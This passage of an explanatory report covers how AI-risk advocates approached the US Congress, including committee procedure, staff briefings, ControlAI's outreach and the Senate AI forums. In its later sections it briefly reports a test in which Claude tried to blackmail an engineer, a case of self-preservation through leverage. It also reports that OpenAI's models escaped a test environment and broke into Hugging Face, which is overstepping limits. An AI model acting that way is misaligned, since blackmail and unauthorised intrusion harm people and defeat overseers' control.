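# How advocates approached the US Congress about AI risk legislation in 2024

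## How Congress handles a bill, and which committees dealt with AI in 2024

In 2024, no US federal law required developers of the most capable AI systems to guard against a catastrophe. Many people asked Congress for such a law, or at least a first step towards one. Small nonprofit groups took proposals to congressional offices, researchers attended closed meetings with senators, former employees of AI companies testified, and constituents wrote and called. The companies sent their own lobbyists. The debate was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and its possible extreme risks. These were mass harm from weapons attacks or cyberattacks that people carry out with the help of AI, or from an AI system that its operators can no longer control.

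The advocates did not get the law they wanted. In June 2025, the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported that Congress had still enacted no broad authority to regulate AI. Politics and money account for some of that, but so, to a good degree, does procedure, which stops most bills long before anyone votes on their merits.

The 118th Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. Democrats held the Senate 51 to 49, counting the independents who caucused with them, and Republicans held the House by a few seats.

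### How a bill becomes law, and where it can fail

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so an outside group that has already drafted one still needs a senator or representative to sponsor it. The member's staff usually take the idea to the chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel, where nonpartisan attorneys put it into statutory language (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025). The member then looks for cosponsors, preferably in both parties, and introduces the bill.

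The next step is referral to committee. In the House, the Speaker, on the advice of the parliamentarian, sends a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, and one of them takes the lead. In the Senate, the whole bill nearly always goes to the committee that covers its main subject. This difference matters a lot for AI because a broad AI bill touches many subjects. If a House bill set up model testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency), made developers liable for damage and tightened export controls, it would go to at least the Science, Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees. Each could work only on its own part, and any of them could choose not to act on it.

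Committees normally take no action on a bill. They receive far more bills than they can study, and each committee's chair, who always comes from the chamber's majority party, decides which ones get a hearing or a vote. The senior member from the other party, called the ranking member, often works closely with the chair but does not control the agenda. An advocate who persuades half the committee but not the chair may therefore make very little progress.

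If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak briefly and then take questions. A bill can advance without a hearing, and committees also hold hearings on subjects for which no bill exists, as they often did with AI. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup that they expect to lose. Subcommittees can hold hearings and do much of the drafting, but only a full committee can report a bill to the chamber.

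A bill reported by a committee goes on a calendar, a list of bills eligible for floor consideration, but may never get a vote. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which of these bills to take up. Most bills that reach the House floor are considered under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For most of the rest, the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets the terms of debate for each bill, and a simple majority can pass it. In 2024, an AI bill therefore could not realistically reach the House floor without the consent of the Republican leadership, and to pass under suspension it also needed many Democratic votes.

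The Senate is slower and gives each senator more power. It can take up a bill at once if nobody objects. A senator can tell the majority leader in advance that he or she will object, which is called a hold, and the leader then often does not try to bring up the bill. Without unanimous consent, the leader has to move to proceed to the bill, and senators can debate that motion without limit. Ending the debate takes a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths agree (normally 60 senators), up to 30 more hours of consideration follow. The leader may have to go through this once for the motion to proceed and again for the bill itself. With 51 votes, Democrats needed at least nine Republicans to reach 60. They also needed floor time, which the leader could use instead to confirm nominees, for whom a simple majority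 is enough to end debate. Even a bill with 60 supporters can fail if the Senate does not set aside a week for it.

Both chambers must then pass the same text. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. If it does not, the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress rarely musters. A bill still pending when the two-year Congress ends lapses, and its sponsor has to start again with a new number and perhaps a new committee chair.

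Experienced staff therefore try to add their text to a bill that has to pass anyway, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. Senate rules usually allow amendments unrelated to the subject of the bill, while House rules are stricter. Members have introduced hundreds of bills containing the term "artificial intelligence" since the 115th Congress began in 2017. By the Congressional Research Service's count, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were AI provisions inside defence or spending legislation. The most expansive of them, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, was one division of that year's NDAA.

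A new government programme also needs two separate laws. An authorization creates the body or programme and sets a limit on how much the government may spend on it. An appropriation, written by a different committee, supplies the money, normally one year at a time. For example, the 2020 act authorized roughly $390 million for NIST's AI work over five years, but the appropriators decided each year how much NIST would receive and could give it less than the authorized amount.

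### The committees that mattered for AI

The table lists the bodies most involved in AI during 2023 and 2024. On the Senate Intelligence and Senate Appropriations committees, the senior minority member has the title of vice chair.

| Committee | Chair | Senior minority member | Its part of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) | Ted Cruz (R-Texas) | NIST, the National Science Foundation, technical standards, consumer protection |
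| Senate Judiciary | Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) | Lindsey Graham (R-South Carolina) | Copyright, liability, criminal law, civil rights |
| Senate Judiciary's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) | Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) | The "Oversight of AI" hearings |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Gary Peters (D-Michigan) | Rand Paul (R-Kentucky) | Federal agencies' own purchase and use of AI; the Department of Homeland Security |
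| Senate Armed Services | Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) | Roger Wicker (R-Mississippi) | Military AI; the Senate's version of the NDAA |
| Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Mark Warner (D-Virginia) | Marco Rubio (R-Florida) | Foreign AI programmes; the intelligence agencies' use of AI |
| Senate Rules and Administration | Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) | Deb Fischer (R-Nebraska) | Federal elections, including deceptive AI-made campaign material |
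| Senate Appropriations | Patty Murray (D-Washington) | Susan Collins (R-Maine) | Yearly funding, including NIST's |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | Frank Lucas (R-Oklahoma) | Zoe Lofgren (D-California) | NIST, the National Science Foundation, civilian research |
| House Energy and Commerce | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R-Washington) | Frank Pallone (D-New Jersey) | Interstate commerce, data privacy, consumer protection |
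| House Judiciary | Jim Jordan (R-Ohio) | Jerrold Nadler (D-New York) | Copyright, courts and liability, competition law |
| House Oversight and Accountability | James Comer (R-Kentucky) | Jamie Raskin (D-Maryland) | Federal agencies' use of AI |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers (R-Alabama) | Adam Smith (D-Washington) | Military AI; the House's version of the NDAA |

Neither chamber had a committee dedicated to AI. Advocates could work out where a proposal would go by identifying which agency would carry it out and which committee oversaw that agency. For frontier AI, the agency was often NIST, because it housed the AI Safety Institute, the government's new body for testing advanced models. Senate Commerce and House Science oversaw NIST, and the Appropriations subcommittees on commerce, justice and science handled its funding. There was no obvious committee for a proposal to create a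 new regulator with licensing powers, or for one that combined liability and export controls.

Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee was the most visible body in the table but had the least formal power, and could not have reported a bill to the Senate. It held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", on subjects including general principles of regulation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of company insiders. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, counted 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony, and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach is a critic of the industry and reads the hearings as a channel for its influence, but the witness count does not depend on that reading.

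Two informal groups worked alongside the committees. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer ran a working group with Senators Martin Heinrich, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, and left the committees to write the legislation. Heinrich and the Republican Rob Portman had founded the other group, the Senate AI Caucus, in 2019, and by autumn 2023 it had 14 senators. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer* credits the caucus with promoting 15 bipartisan bills that became law, on matters such as federal agencies' use of AI, research funding and the study of deepfakes. A caucus cannot mark up bills, but this one's record suggests that modest AI measures with support in both parties could become law, at least when they required little of private companies.

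### Who works in a member's office

Each of the 535 voting members runs an office with its own habits and priorities. The chief of staff manages the office and is usually the member's closest political adviser. The legislative director oversees policy work and advises on votes. Legislative assistants work under the director, and each covers a set of subjects. They read proposals, meet outside groups, draft memos and speeches, work with the Legislative Counsel on bill text, and recommend whether the member should cosponsor legislation. Legislative correspondents, generally in their first or second job, answer the mail, track what constituents write about, and often cover a few minor policy subjects. Staff assistants answer the phone and greet visitors. A scheduler manages the member's calendar, and a communications director deals with the press.

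Congressional offices are small for the work they have to do. A representative may employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom work in the home district. Senate offices are about three times as large on average, though this varies with the size of the state. In a House office, one legislative assistant may handle foreign affairs, finance, energy and technology, and may have only an hour a week for AI.

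Committees have their own staff, about a quarter of the congressional total, and the chair and the ranking member hire separately. Committee staff tend to be older, better paid and more specialized than staff in personal offices. Each side has a staff director, who oversees counsels and professional staff members, and these staff do most of the detailed drafting when the committee takes up a bill. For an advocate with a specific amendment, one committee counsel can be more useful than a dozen personal offices, but is also harder to get a meeting with.

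Outsiders mostly meet staff because members have little time. By one common estimate, members spend only about a quarter of their working time on policy and the rest on constituents, fundraising, travel and votes. The average senator sits on three or four committees and cannot master the business of all of them, so members delegate heavily. A meeting with the legislative assistant often decides the matter, because the member will hear only that assistant's account of the proposal, if anything. Staff turnover is high, however, so an advocate who has spent months explaining AI to one assistant may have to start over with a successor.

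### What Congress knew and wanted at the start of 2024

Congress had studied AI for years without much public notice. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 changed that, and by April 2023 Schumer had promised bipartisan legislation. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to regulate AI at the first of the Blumenthal and Hawley hearings.

Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, and the heads of the three leading developers: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also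 signed. The statement proposed no policy, but advocates could now tell sceptical staffers that the people building the technology shared their worry about it.

Some members already took the danger seriously. Young, a Republican and former Marine, told Bloomberg Government that one of the scariest things he had learned was how someone might use AI to design a lethal biological weapon. Rounds, a fellow Republican in the same working group, said the senators' briefings that summer were partly meant to make colleagues comfortable with AI, so that they would not see it as a "boogeyman". The two attitudes are in some tension, and advocates for safety rules met both in the same offices.

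Almost 50 people spoke at Altman's appearance and at the eight hearings and three Senate briefings that followed it by early August 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023). Hundreds of private meetings also took place. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said his organization was talking with congressional offices every week.

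The number of AI bills depends on which bills are included. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* counts bills that focused on AI or had provisions that did. It found at least 75 in the 117th Congress, six of which became law, and at least 40 in the first six months of the 118th, none of which had become law. The law firm Mintz (2023) used a looser test and by September 2023 had found more than 100 bills that at least mentioned artificial intelligence.

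Few of these bills had much to do with frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's list of their subjects includes training for federal employees, disclosure of AI use, export controls, bans on particular uses, and support for AI in weather modelling, wildfire detection, precision agriculture and airport safety. It does not include general safety duties for the developers of the most powerful systems. As the 2024 session opened, Tech Policy Press counted six proposals on the disclosure of AI-generated content alone. IDDP (2023), an institute at George Washington University that studies data and politics, found that the new bills, unlike those in the previous Congress, seemed to acknowledge existential risk as well as nearer harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, though in a scattered way. By October 2023, the law firm Covington & Burling had identified three proposals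 for a comprehensive regime, two in the Senate and one in the House (*U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2023). One of them, Schumer's, was a framework that described what a law should do but contained no statutory text.

So advocates in early 2024 found members who were curious about AI, often worried by it, and mostly not yet committed to any bill on its extreme risks. But advocates had little time to make use of this openness. All 435 House seats, a third of the Senate and the presidency were up for election in November, and groups that dealt with Congress had warned Bloomberg Law as early as August 2023 that the campaign might crowd AI out. The House then lost three weeks of October 2023 after a few Republicans joined Democrats in removing Speaker Kevin McCarthy. When members left for their summer recess in 2024, they planned to spend 35 more days in Washington that year, News From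 The States reported.

### How few bills became law

The 118th Congress enacted 274 public laws, 34 in its 2023 session and 240 in its 2024 session. That is the lowest total for any Congress in the National Archives' *Previous Sessions of Congress Public Law Numbers*, which goes back to 1993. It is probably also the lowest since at least 1951, since every earlier Congress in that period had passed more than 280 laws, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session*.

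| Congress | Years | Control of House, Senate and presidency | Public laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112th | 2011–2013 | Divided | 283 |
| 113th | 2013–2014 | Divided | 296 |
| 114th | 2015–2017 | Divided | 329 |
| 115th | 2017–2019 | Republican | 442 |
| 116th | 2019–2021 | Divided | 344 |
| 117th | 2021–2023 | Democratic | 362 |
| 118th | 2023–2025 | Divided | 274 |

Divided control explains much of the pattern, as Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) argues. In the 112th, 113th and 118th Congresses, the three lowest in the table, Republicans ran the House while Democrats held the Senate and the White House. PolitiFact adds that presidential election years are notorious for a lack of bipartisan cooperation. Raw totals exaggerate the long-run decline, because Congress now puts more into each law. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) points out that individual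 laws grew longer as the average fell from about 828 bills per Congress in the 1950s to 355 across the last five full Congresses.

Those 274 laws came from nearly 19,000 bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *Current Congress on track to end as least productive*, so about one in seventy became law. That rate is a little misleading for any single proposal, because members introduce many bills to make a point, without expecting them to pass, and the text of a failed bill sometimes reappears in a successful one.

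The laws were also concentrated at the end of the Congress. Roll Call had counted only 106 by late October 2024. Almost all the rest came in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the next Congress. The President approved 116 of them between 23 December and 6 January, according to the National Archives' *118th Congress*, so press totals from December are far too low. Many of these late laws named post offices. The defence bill, which the President signed on 23 December, was much longer and filled 794 of the session's 3,236 pages of new law.

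## Briefing congressional staff one office at a time

The simplest way to approach Congress is to email staffers and ask for a meeting. In the spring of 2023, few people worried about extreme AI risks had tried this. Akash Wasil, then at the Center for AI Safety, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional staffers that May and June. In December, he and a forum user called hath published a written dialogue about the meetings, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, which later advocates used as a guide. It covers only one person's impressions, but it is unusually detailed, and Wasil discusses frankly what he would do differently.

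### Getting the meetings

Wasil had done little policy work before. One of his projects at the Center was a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for public comments on AI accountability. The project got him thinking about which part of government would run a licensing regime for frontier AI and what information it would need to assess. He wanted to know how policymakers would react.

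The vast majority of the AI governance people Wasil spoke to had never talked to a congressional staffer, and the few who had talked to one had not discussed AI risk. He asked 10 to 20 of them whether he should meet staffers himself. Most thought the work was important and neglected but had no firm advice. Several told him to go, especially if he used certain tactics, while one fairly prominent figure explicitly told him not to. The worry was that a clumsy newcomer could damage the efforts of people already working in Washington, which Wasil thought was reasonable up to a point. The trip was his own idea, but the Center approved it. Rumours still spread that he had acted unilaterally, and he later wished he had circulated a document beforehand explaining his reasoning, the risks and whom he had consulted.

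To prepare, he questioned people who dealt with policymakers, read books about Congress, and role-played meetings with policymakers he knew, asking them for blunt criticism. He also practised in lower-stakes meetings. Then he sent technology policy staffers a short mass email that gave his affiliation, described the Center in a bullet point or two, and mentioned the comment he was writing for the Commerce Department. The number of replies impressed him, and he doubted that any other subject would have got so many. The pending comment probably helped too, since he could ask staffers for advice on it.

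### What staffers asked and what they thought

He met mostly with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, and with a few legislative directors, in their offices or by video. He began by asking whether they had questions or wanted to hear what he was working on, and they usually asked him to start. He introduced himself and the Center, said he was focused on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined some of his ideas for regulation, and stopped for questions. After the Center published its statement on extinction risk at the end of May, he cited that too.

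Many of the staffers' questions were basic, such as what a large language model was and how many companies were building frontier systems. Some staffers asked what to do about deepfakes, and some wanted to hear more about extinction. Others asked how the government could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Concern about losing to China has persisted. In September 2026, Speaker Mike Johnson gave it as his reason for opposing emergency legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

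Wasil had expected some ridicule but met very little. Most staffers had no settled opinion about AI risk. Some said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security, and a few were already worried about something like Skynet, the rogue military system in the *Terminator* films. But staffers who were worried rarely went on to work on the issue. They were typically glad that somebody else was thinking about it and didn't expect their own member to take it up. Wasil thought his main effect was to move AI risk a little higher on lists that already held a hundred other priorities.

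In about 10% of offices, or five to seven if every meeting was with a different office, he heard that the member was very interested and was considering introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who both cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to move legislation. Two members of Congress met him because their staff introduced him. He came to think the trip was valuable mostly because he found those few allies. He later introduced several of them to Thomas Larsen, the founder of the Center for AI Policy.

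He sent everyone the finished comment and wrote personally to the people he had especially good meetings with. The comment was more than 20 pages long, which he decided was far too much for this audience. Halfway through the trip he started bringing a printed one-page summary. He wished he had also brought business cards, which people in Washington seemed to love.

His larger regret was that he had no draft bill for the licensing regime. Staffer after staffer asked whether he had one, and he thought they took visitors who brought one more seriously. The Legislative Counsel's attorneys can do the drafting, but someone has to tell them which agency should do what, and to whom, and a busy staffer is unlikely to work that out. One commenter on the dialogue added that staffers get annoyed when a visitor brings them an unfamiliar problem and expects them to think of the solution.

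Few people in AI governance could have met the request in 2023. Another commenter said that, until recently, the field had very few requests to make of government. Wasil replied that most public proposals were still lists of headings, such as licensing or information security requirements. He thought researchers avoided bill text partly because it is less interesting to write and partly because a bill has to state what will happen, without the caveats that an academic paper can add to its recommendations. He also blamed a habit of gatekeeping that discouraged capable people from trying.

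### Committees and courtesy

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 and reported little success. The commenter noted that Wasil's account of his meetings never used the words "committee" or "chair". They estimated that a fifth of the members hold more than 80% of the power, and said that members in the less powerful half are the easiest to visit. They saw the job of those members' staff as making as many people as possible feel heard, and thought some were hired because they are good at pretending to listen. Wasil might therefore have spent two months meeting friendly people who could not help him.

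The percentages are guesses, and the commenter was unsure whether power had since moved from the chairs to the party leaders. The main point is still strong, given how much the chairs control.

Wasil agreed that committees were extremely important, especially for anyone promoting a particular bill. He wrote that such an advocate should identify the one to three committees in each chamber that might receive the bill, hope for a sympathetic chair, and find at least one committee member willing to make the bill a priority. He did not say how many of his own meetings had been with those committees' staff. His answer was reasonable for exploratory meetings, because without a bill he had no particular committee to win over, but it would have been a weak excuse a year later, when advocates had bills to promote.

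He had partly anticipated the objection about courtesy. He warned in the dialogue that staffers are supposed to be kind and won't tell visitors they have wasted their time, so he paid more attention to what staffers did after the meeting. Some sent him work their offices were drafting, some kept writing with questions, and some introduced him to colleagues. Only a minority did any of this, but a staffer who is just being polite has little reason to share a draft.

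The number of meetings is harder to interpret. Wasil is the only source for it, and it is a range, which hath puts at 60 to 80 at one point in the dialogue. It shows that access was easy in mid-2023, since a newcomer could fill two months with meetings by sending a mass email. It is weak evidence of opinion in Congress as a whole. Even 70 separate offices would be only 13% of the 535, and the staffers who answered an email about AI were presumably more curious than those who ignored it. No one recorded what the staffers believed beforehand, so how many minds he changed cannot be worked out from the count.

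### How blunt to be about extinction

Wasil was open about the possibility that people might lose control of AI, but he presented it as one of several dangers, including deliberate misuse and races between developers, and rarely made it his main point. By December he thought he should have emphasized it more. He also complained that the AI safety community in Washington discouraged its members from saying what they really believed and steered them towards saying what would be well received. He granted that some of them would lose influence if they were completely direct, but he thought the pressure had gone much too far and had slowed new policy work.

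Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has argued more forcefully for bluntness. He began meeting congressional staffers in the summer of 2023, and their response helped persuade him that the public was ready for a book on the subject. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner in late 2024 at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He said that AI systems that improve themselves could wipe out humanity, and that the process might start within three years.

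Soares makes this argument with his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that people who stress a danger they consider secondary tend to sound evasive, and that officials notice. They also argue that rules against deepfakes or AI-assisted bioterrorism would not stop a company from building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, and that there may be no time to lead officials gradually from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. By courage, Soares means saying plainly what the danger is, which he thinks people can do politely.

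Several commenters who shared much of Soares's concern disagreed with him about tactics. Much of the argument was about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. He thought the mild text had let politicians such as Ted Cruz treat it as red tape for an ordinary young industry. One of the drafters thought instead that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. A commenter asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would hardly have supported it. The commenter also thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, whatever tone advocates took. Soares replied that staffers had been receptive as early as 2023, and that blunt advocates had done much to show members of Congress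 worrying experiments.

Soares concedes that the veto fits both his view and the drafter's. His best evidence comes from private conversations, most of which he is not free to describe, and in mid-2025 no member of Congress who had praised the book in private would endorse it in public. The drafter also argued, in a point that applies to Wasil's choice, that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, later cited the book by name in publicly announcing the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, which he developed in consultation with Soares.

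### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The UK provides better evidence on candour because advocates there asked lawmakers to do something in public. ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, split roughly equally between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she recommends Wasil's dialogue to anyone attempting the same in the United States.

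Much of her method resembles his. She sent cold emails, followed up relentlessly, and ended each meeting by asking which colleague might also be interested. But she mostly met lawmakers, and held only eight further meetings with staff alone. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so a visitor has fewer people to get through before reaching the member. She used the staff meetings to test new arguments, because staffers asked more questions and told her frankly what they hadn't understood.

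The lawmakers knew about as little as Wasil's staffers had. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually from occasional use of a chatbot, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. She handed over the Center for AI Safety's statement and let them read the signatories' names instead of opening with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, which a stranger would have to prove on the spot. When some lawmakers suspected the company heads on the list of hyping their own products, she answered that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

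ControlAI then asked each lawmaker to support a short statement that cited the extinction warning and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. One in three agreed. In a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI first showed the text to a number of MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 first briefings, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against leading with extinction when addressing the public, but acknowledges that it worked on parliamentarians.

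So the word did not end the conversation, at least with people who had agreed to meet. But alarming them was not enough. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what they could actually do, since a person could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do about it. The staffers who asked for a bill had much the same complaint, and she now brings up practical steps earlier in the meeting.

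By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them at Westminster. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author report that the share of briefed lawmakers who signed had risen to about 48.5%, excluding those who already supported the campaign. García Martínez thinks momentum explains much of the growth. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get, and after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues. Both lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. They conclude that the campaign deserves more money.

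Some of their own figures are less encouraging. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, they counted at least 530 documented meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its allies, against about one for ControlAI, which was instead talking to backbenchers, lawmakers who hold no ministerial office. Wasil had faced a similar objection about committees. The signatures did lead to two debates in the House of Lords and, in March 2026, a cross-party amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. By early May the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

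### Briefings in Washington after 2024

ControlAI took the same approach to Washington in mid-2025 and had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). lgonza adds that the meetings included 18 members of Congress and that the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee did the work over about nine months. ControlAI's website gives the total as over 100 "members of Congress and staff", which a hurried reader could take to mean over 100 members. A volunteer's *Cheat sheet* for meetings with legislators mislabels the 140 British briefings as "congressional". These small slips make the campaign appear to have reached far more American lawmakers than it has. Unlike the British signatures, the US totals don't measure agreement.

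The offices still needed the briefings. García Martínez quotes an advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024, this advocate met at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, more than 18 months after Wasil's trip and after two years of hearings, the advocate met a representative who did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model reaches its answers.

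Members began to raise extreme risks themselves. At a 2025 House hearing on competition with China, Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. The company's answer did little to reassure him, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. In April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with company executives, academics and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed the House Homeland Security Committee that month on models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

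It is hard to say how much of this change came from years of staff meetings, because the steepest rise in concern followed events that advocates did not cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, then introduced a House bill that would let regulators throttle, suspend or shut down a dangerous system. ControlAI and the AI Policy Network both support it, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. The incident prompted the bill, though the advocates' earlier work may have made it easier to find sponsors and supporters quickly.

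In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, said of Coxon's warning that most politicians had never heard from a researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. That is doubtful if taken literally, since researchers had been speaking to senators since 2023, but it is easier to believe given that Wasil's 50 to 70 meetings had reached two members and ControlAI's visits to more than 90 offices had reached 18. When Congress returned on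 14 September, the House had four legislative days left before the midterm campaign, and The Straits Times found no AI bill that looked close to becoming law by then.

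## The Senate forums, the House task force and their two reports

Wasil had to email strangers to reach Congress, but in autumn 2023 a small group of senators invited more than 150 AI experts to nine closed meetings. The group published a report in May 2024 on what Congress should do. The House set up its own task force, which reported that December. Both groups were bipartisan and had the backing of party leaders, but neither produced a comprehensive bill.

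### A working group outside the committees

Schumer set out his aims in June 2023 in his SAFE Innovation Framework. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security covered workers' livelihoods as well as national defence, and accountability covered misinformation, bias, copyright and liability. Foundations meant democratic values, including fair elections. Explainability covered what developers should have to tell the government and the public about their systems. The framework was a list of goals and imposed no duties on anyone, though Schumer's goals mattered more than most senators' because he was majority leader.

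Schumer argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums". His list of subjects included "guarding against doomsday scenarios", according to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023). Rounds, Heinrich and Young joined him as hosts. The four senators' 2024 report as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, is usually called the roadmap. It explains that AI does not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction and that the senators wanted to complement the committees' work. The explanation is fair, but anything the group agreed on would have to go back to the committees it had bypassed.

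The group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023. The last was the first classified session for all senators that dealt only with AI. The forums followed between September and December. The guest counts in the table come from Miller's tracker.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
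| 3 | 1 November | The workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The four hosts issued the invitations. In the roadmap they say they wanted each forum to include developers and users of AI from startups to established companies, suppliers of hardware and software, academics, think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders. The roadmap does not describe how they chose individuals. At least five people attended twice, including Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir.

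Critics objected most to the first forum, where about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from large technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Later sessions were more balanced. After six forums, Miller counted 108 guests, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Civil society here included unions, civil rights groups and think tanks as politically far apart as the Center for American Progress and the Heritage Foundation. The national security forum and its 21 guests again leaned towards industry, but they included two civil liberties groups and one union leader, who reminded the contractors there that the "big bets" they wanted on AI would be made with taxpayers' money.

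The other complaint was about secrecy. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but they were not allowed to ask questions, and the press could not attend. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who was there, called closed sessions for technology executives a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. The hosts argued that experts would challenge each other more candidly in private, and some senators found the format useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected very little and said she learned a lot. But the format also favoured confident talkers. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, got a notable amount of the time, partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing.

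At the first forum, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and senators cited this for months. But without a transcript, no company head had to say on the record which regulation they would accept, which was another loss for advocates.

### The forum on doomsday scenarios

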